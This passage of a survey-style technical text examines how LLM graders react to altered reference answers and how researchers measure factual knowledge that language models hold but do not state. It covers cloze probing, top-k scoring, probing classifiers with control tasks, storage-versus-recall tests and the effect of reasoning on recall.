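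The table shows the percentage of graders' verdicts that were correct on SciQ, a set of science questions. "Original" and "replaced" refer to the reference answer.

| Grader | Original (random set) | Replaced at random | Original (plausible set) | Replaced plausibly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
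| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

In each column, the right verdict is "incorrect" for half of the answers, so a grader that rejected every answer would score 50%. GPT-4o scored about that, at 49.8%, and Lee and colleagues found that most of the errors were rejections of answers that matched the replaced reference. Llama 3.3 scored only 36.2%, so it must also have accepted at least 28% of the answers that contradicted the reference.

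The cause appears to be a conflict between the reference and the grader's own answer. The grader's accuracy hardly changed when the researchers instead replaced the reference with its own wrong answer to the question. Graders also overrode the reference more often on facts that never change than on fast-changing ones. Augenstein reports the reverse for passages, but the tasks and models differ, and an error in the reference may be more obvious when it concerns a settled scientific fact.

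Lee and colleagues conclude that even strong graders are vulnerable and that larger models are no better. Their GPT-5 results don't fit this conclusion well, since the model lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B also did far better than the ordinary one. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step did not have the same benefit. On SciQ with random replacements, it increased the model's loss from 48.7 to 66.2 points, while more direct instructions reduced it to 34.1.

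For an ordinary benchmark the damage is limited, because the grader's own answer usually agrees with the reference. If 3% of the references are wrong or out of date and the grader overrides half of them, scores move by at most 1.5 points, and some of those changes will credit true answers. Chandak and colleagues found close agreement between people and model graders for answer matching, which is consistent with a small effect.

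The same grader could invalidate a test based on entity substitution, where every reference answer contradicts most models' knowledge. It might reject "Taiwan" in the First World War example, marking a model wrong even though it had read the altered passage correctly. Researchers can check for this by giving the grader exact copies of the substituted reference answers, all of which it should accept.

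## Knowledge a model holds but does not state

Artefacts and leaked test items make scores too high, but a score can also be too low because a model may fail to give a fact it stored in training. Inoculation brings out some such knowledge, and a passage that contradicts a stored fact can override it. Researchers have also looked for unstated knowledge by rewording questions, checking the answers a model ranked below its first choice, and examining its internal states.

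### Fill-in-the-blank sentences

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tested what BERT had stored in pre-training by having it fill the blank in sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". They did not fine-tune the model. They wrote one sentence template for each of 41 types of fact from Wikidata, and BERT ranked about 21,000 candidate words for each blank. The larger version of BERT ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the facts and in its top ten for about 60%.

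Petroni and colleagues call such a score a lower bound on what a model knows, because the model recalled some facts better with a different template. Strict marking also lowered the score. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", BERT's first choice was "dogs", which counted as wrong because the reference answer was "dog". *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes later work that significantly raised BERT's scores by using more varied prompts.

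The lower-bound argument accounts for wording but not for guessing, which raises scores. Always giving the most common answer for each type of fact would have scored 22.0% on the same questions. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, also cites evidence that BERT can guess from superficial clues in the words. One published example is a question about the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. BERT's top five answers were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna, with Rome and Florence practically tied. Florence is correct, but someone could produce the same list just by recognising the name as Italian.

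### Five tries instead of one

In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat a right answer as evidence of stored knowledge even when it is not the model's most probable token. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the right answer appears among the model's k most probable tokens. They report that Llama 3 8B scored 17.2% on DBpedia, a database of facts derived from Wikipedia, when only the top token counted, and 57.9% when any of the top five did.

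Much of that rise could come from having five tries. Suppose a model knows 7% of the answers and can narrow each of the others down to nine equally likely candidates. The expected scores are

top one: 0.07 + 0.93 × 1/9 = 0.17

top five: 0.07 + 0.93 × 5/9 = 0.59

These are close to the published figures, yet on 93% of the questions this imaginary model cannot distinguish the right candidate from the other eight. Narrowing the candidates to nine takes some knowledge, such as that Conti was probably Italian, but the model doesn't hold the fact itself.

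The marking was also lenient, because a token counted as a hit if it shared three consecutive characters with the right answer. "Poland" would match "Finland", for example. Longer lists produce more accidental matches, and with 100 tokens Llama 3 8B reached 90.5% on popular subjects. The 57.9% figure is doubtful, because the paper's appendix gives top-five scores of 48.3%, 42.4% and 36.9% for popular, less popular and rare subjects, and no average of these can be as high as 57.9%.

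A second experiment in the same paper gave the model only one try. The prompt had told models to answer "unsure" if they didn't know, so Tao, Wang and colleagues blocked that reply, took the most probable informative token instead and let the model continue from there. On popular DBpedia subjects, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Some of the new correct answers will have been lucky guesses, but the experiment can also miss knowledge, because it recovers nothing from questions that a model answered wrongly with confidence. The smaller model's gain of 3.8 points was far below the 40 points suggested by the top-five score.

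### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

A list of top answers shows only whether the right one is near the top. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead ask whether a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. They collect many plausible answers to a question, score each one using the model, and pair every right answer with every wrong one. The degree of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

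K(q; S) = (1 / |Ω|) × Σ<sub>(a, ã) ∈ Ω</sub> 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

Here q is the question, S is the scoring method, and Ω is the set of all pairs of a right answer a and a wrong answer ã. The bracket equals 1 if the right answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. Knowledge is complete if K = 1.

K depends on the scoring method, which lets the researchers compare what a model expresses with what can be read inside it. They used three external scores, all based on probabilities the model assigns to its output:

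- **Answer probability:** how likely the model is to produce the answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
- **Length-adjusted probability:** the same, averaged per token so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.
- **Self-check:** the model sees the question with a proposed answer and judges whether it is correct. The score is the probability of "correct".

The internal score comes from a probing classifier, a small model trained on another model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that model computes between input and output. The classifier takes the hidden state for a question and an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. *Inside-Out* defines a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a significantly higher average K than any external score.

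In one published example, the question for Gemma 2 9B is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Two of the six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", count as right, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Answer | Answer probability | Length-adjusted | Self-check | Probing classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
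| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

By answer probability, "Volvo" beats every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" comes last, so three of the eight pairs are right. The self-check gets five right. "Volvo Buses" beats three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count, and "Volvo" beats two. The classifier gets all eight right, although it gives neither right answer a probability above one half and puts "Volvo" only slightly ahead of "BMW Group", at 0.080 to 0.065. A perfect K therefore means that the order is right, but the classifier may still be far from certain.

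### The gap between internal and external scores

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, all of which are hard to guess. For each question, a model gave its most likely answer and another 1,000 sampled from its output distribution. The researchers added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where it was missing, and a larger Qwen model graded every answer.

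The probing classifier gave a higher K than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%. For example, if the best external score ordered 50% of the pairs correctly, the classifier would order 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The self-check was always the best external score, so the models were better at recognising right answers than at producing them.

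For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the reference answer in 1,000 attempts, but the classifier ranked it above every wrong candidate when it was added. Under a stricter definition, which also required an answer probability below 0.01 and no other right answer among the samples, the figure was 7.2%. Spouse questions had over 200 distinct candidates on average, so the classifier is unlikely to have ranked the right answer first by luck on those questions.

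The practical gain was much smaller than 40%. The models' most likely answers were correct for 21.2% of questions. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the classifier scored highest raised it to 23.7%. The classifier would have reached 32.0% with missing reference answers added to the samples, but a real system has no reference answers to add. The samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of questions, so the classifier often picked a wrong answer even when a correct one was available.

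### Has the classifier learned the task itself?

These results count as hidden knowledge only if the probing classifier reads information that the language model has stored. A classifier trained on labelled examples might instead learn to do the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They studied classifiers that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, and trained the same classifiers on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random but fixed label. "Dog" might always have label 17, for example. Since the labels have nothing to do with grammar, the classifier can succeed only by memorising them. The difference is called selectivity:

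selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Classifier | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two classifiers are almost equally accurate, but the neural network can learn arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo represents. The linear classifier's result is better evidence. A control task checks whether a probing classifier can score well by learning the labels itself, much as a partial-input test checks whether a model can score well on a benchmark without the full input.

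This check can mislead, because low selectivity may not always be the classifier's fault. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method still scored 74.48% on random labels, even though the researchers' other experiments had found it the least able to learn the task by itself. They concluded that the hidden states may help with the random task too. Researchers still use control tasks, and now fit them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies hidden states from different points in a model's reasoning, where position alone could predict the label. One of its controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so position cannot help tell them apart.

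*Inside-Out* reports no control task, but Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions. Their classifier is linear, like the more selective one above. They removed test questions from its training set, so it could not directly learn who made the Volvo B58. They trained it only on questions the language model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so that it would learn to separate answers to one question, not just detect whether the model knew the subject. K also compares answers to the same question. This matters because *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that such classifiers get much of their accuracy from superficial patterns in the questions, which are the same for every answer being compared.

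Patterns in the answers are harder to rule out. The filters removed repeated questions but not all repeated answers, so the classifier could have learned that certain manufacturers or record labels are often right, much as closed-book models reuse answers from their training set. However, the gap also appeared for spouses, whose names seldom recur. In the training examples, every right answer was also the model's own first choice and matched the reference exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a setting that makes output more random. The classifier might therefore have learned to prefer probable answers or neatly written names. A preference for probable answers would fail when the model never produced the right one. The researchers added those missing answers from a database, so a preference for neat names could help there, but it could not separate the right name from any wrong names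 that were just as neat. Training the same classifier on answers without their questions, as in a choices-only test, would show how well it can do from such patterns alone.

The precautions make it unlikely that the classifier learned the whole task from its 2,000 training questions, which cannot supply facts about unrelated people and products. It is still uncertain how much of the 40% gap is knowledge. The definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external one, but the study tried only three, and a better prompt might get the model to express the same knowledge.

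### Facts never stored and facts not recalled

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for such prompts without a probing classifier, so they could test commercial models whose internal states are not public. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and asked about each in two kinds of setting.

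1. To test whether a model has stored the fact, they give it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, and have it either continue the sentence or answer a question about it. The fact counts as stored if the model is right in more than half of its gradable replies on either task. The model may not reason first.
2. To test whether the model can recall the fact, they ask four questions without the article. Two ask where Oasis played its first gig, in different words, and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The model has to be right more than half the time on all four, with or without reasoning.

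GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the 13 models, passed the storage test on 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning. Smaller models more often had not stored the fact. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share stored but not recalled grew.

The models missed rare facts mainly because they failed to recall facts they had stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed articles and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed, but it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the first group and 63.3% from the second. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the article, but 74% when the question reversed it. When the researchers offered four options, reversed questions were no harder for any of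 the 13 models. The models could apparently recognise answers that they could not produce, as with the self-check in *Inside-Out*.

Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because storage requires only one success in two tasks while recall requires four out of four. If results were independent, a model with a 90% chance of passing any single question, with or without the article, would appear to have stored 1 − 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 99% of the facts but to recall only 0.9<sup>4</sup> = 66%, much like the strongest models in the study. As with cluster accuracy, results on the same fact tend to be correlated, so the real effect is smaller. Comparing results on one question asked with and without the article would remove the imbalance.

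The storage test may also be too easy, because a model might work out the answer from the context the articles supply, which averages about 116 words. Calderon and colleagues told their question-writing program to avoid guessable answers, but a test on articles written after a model's training would measure how often the context alone is enough. They also note that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts, so the 95–98% may not hold for other sources.

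Their results suggest another reading of *Inside-Out*. A different prompt might bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's hidden states. But the two studies did not test the same facts, and *Inside-Out* used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, for which missing facts are a larger part of the problem.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning helped even with questions that have no steps to work through, such as where Oasis first played. In models built to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had classed as stored but not recalled. For facts that were not stored, they report 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. This lower rate roughly measures how often reasoning reaches an answer by inference or luck, though inference may be easier for stored facts because a model is likely to know more about the same subject. Even with reasoning,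 the strongest models failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, which kept each model's stored knowledge the same. With up to 100 answers per question, reasoning increased the share of questions that a model got right at least once, nearly doubling it for Qwen on one dataset. Some of these right answers may have been guesses, as with the top-five score, but both conditions had the same number of tries. Reasoning also improved accuracy on a single try. Complex questions gained no more than simple ones, which suggests that the benefit did not come from breaking a problem into steps.

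Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. With this filler, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, the source of the questions in *Inside-Out*. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching to reasoning mode did not explain the whole gain. On SimpleQA-Verified, filler stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens, and it never matched real reasoning.

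The content of the reasoning accounted for most of the rest. The models tended to list related facts before answering. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues extracted these facts, deleted any statement that revealed the answer, and put the list in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement. This method resembles the storage test of Calderon and colleagues, except that the model wrote the helpful context itself.

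A model can also invent that context. The researchers checked the facts in each piece of reasoning with a search engine and found that reasoning with false facts ended in a wrong answer substantially more often. The false facts may not have caused all of those wrong answers, since harder questions may lead to more of both. Choosing the attempts whose stated facts were all correct improved accuracy, but it required checking those facts against an outside source.
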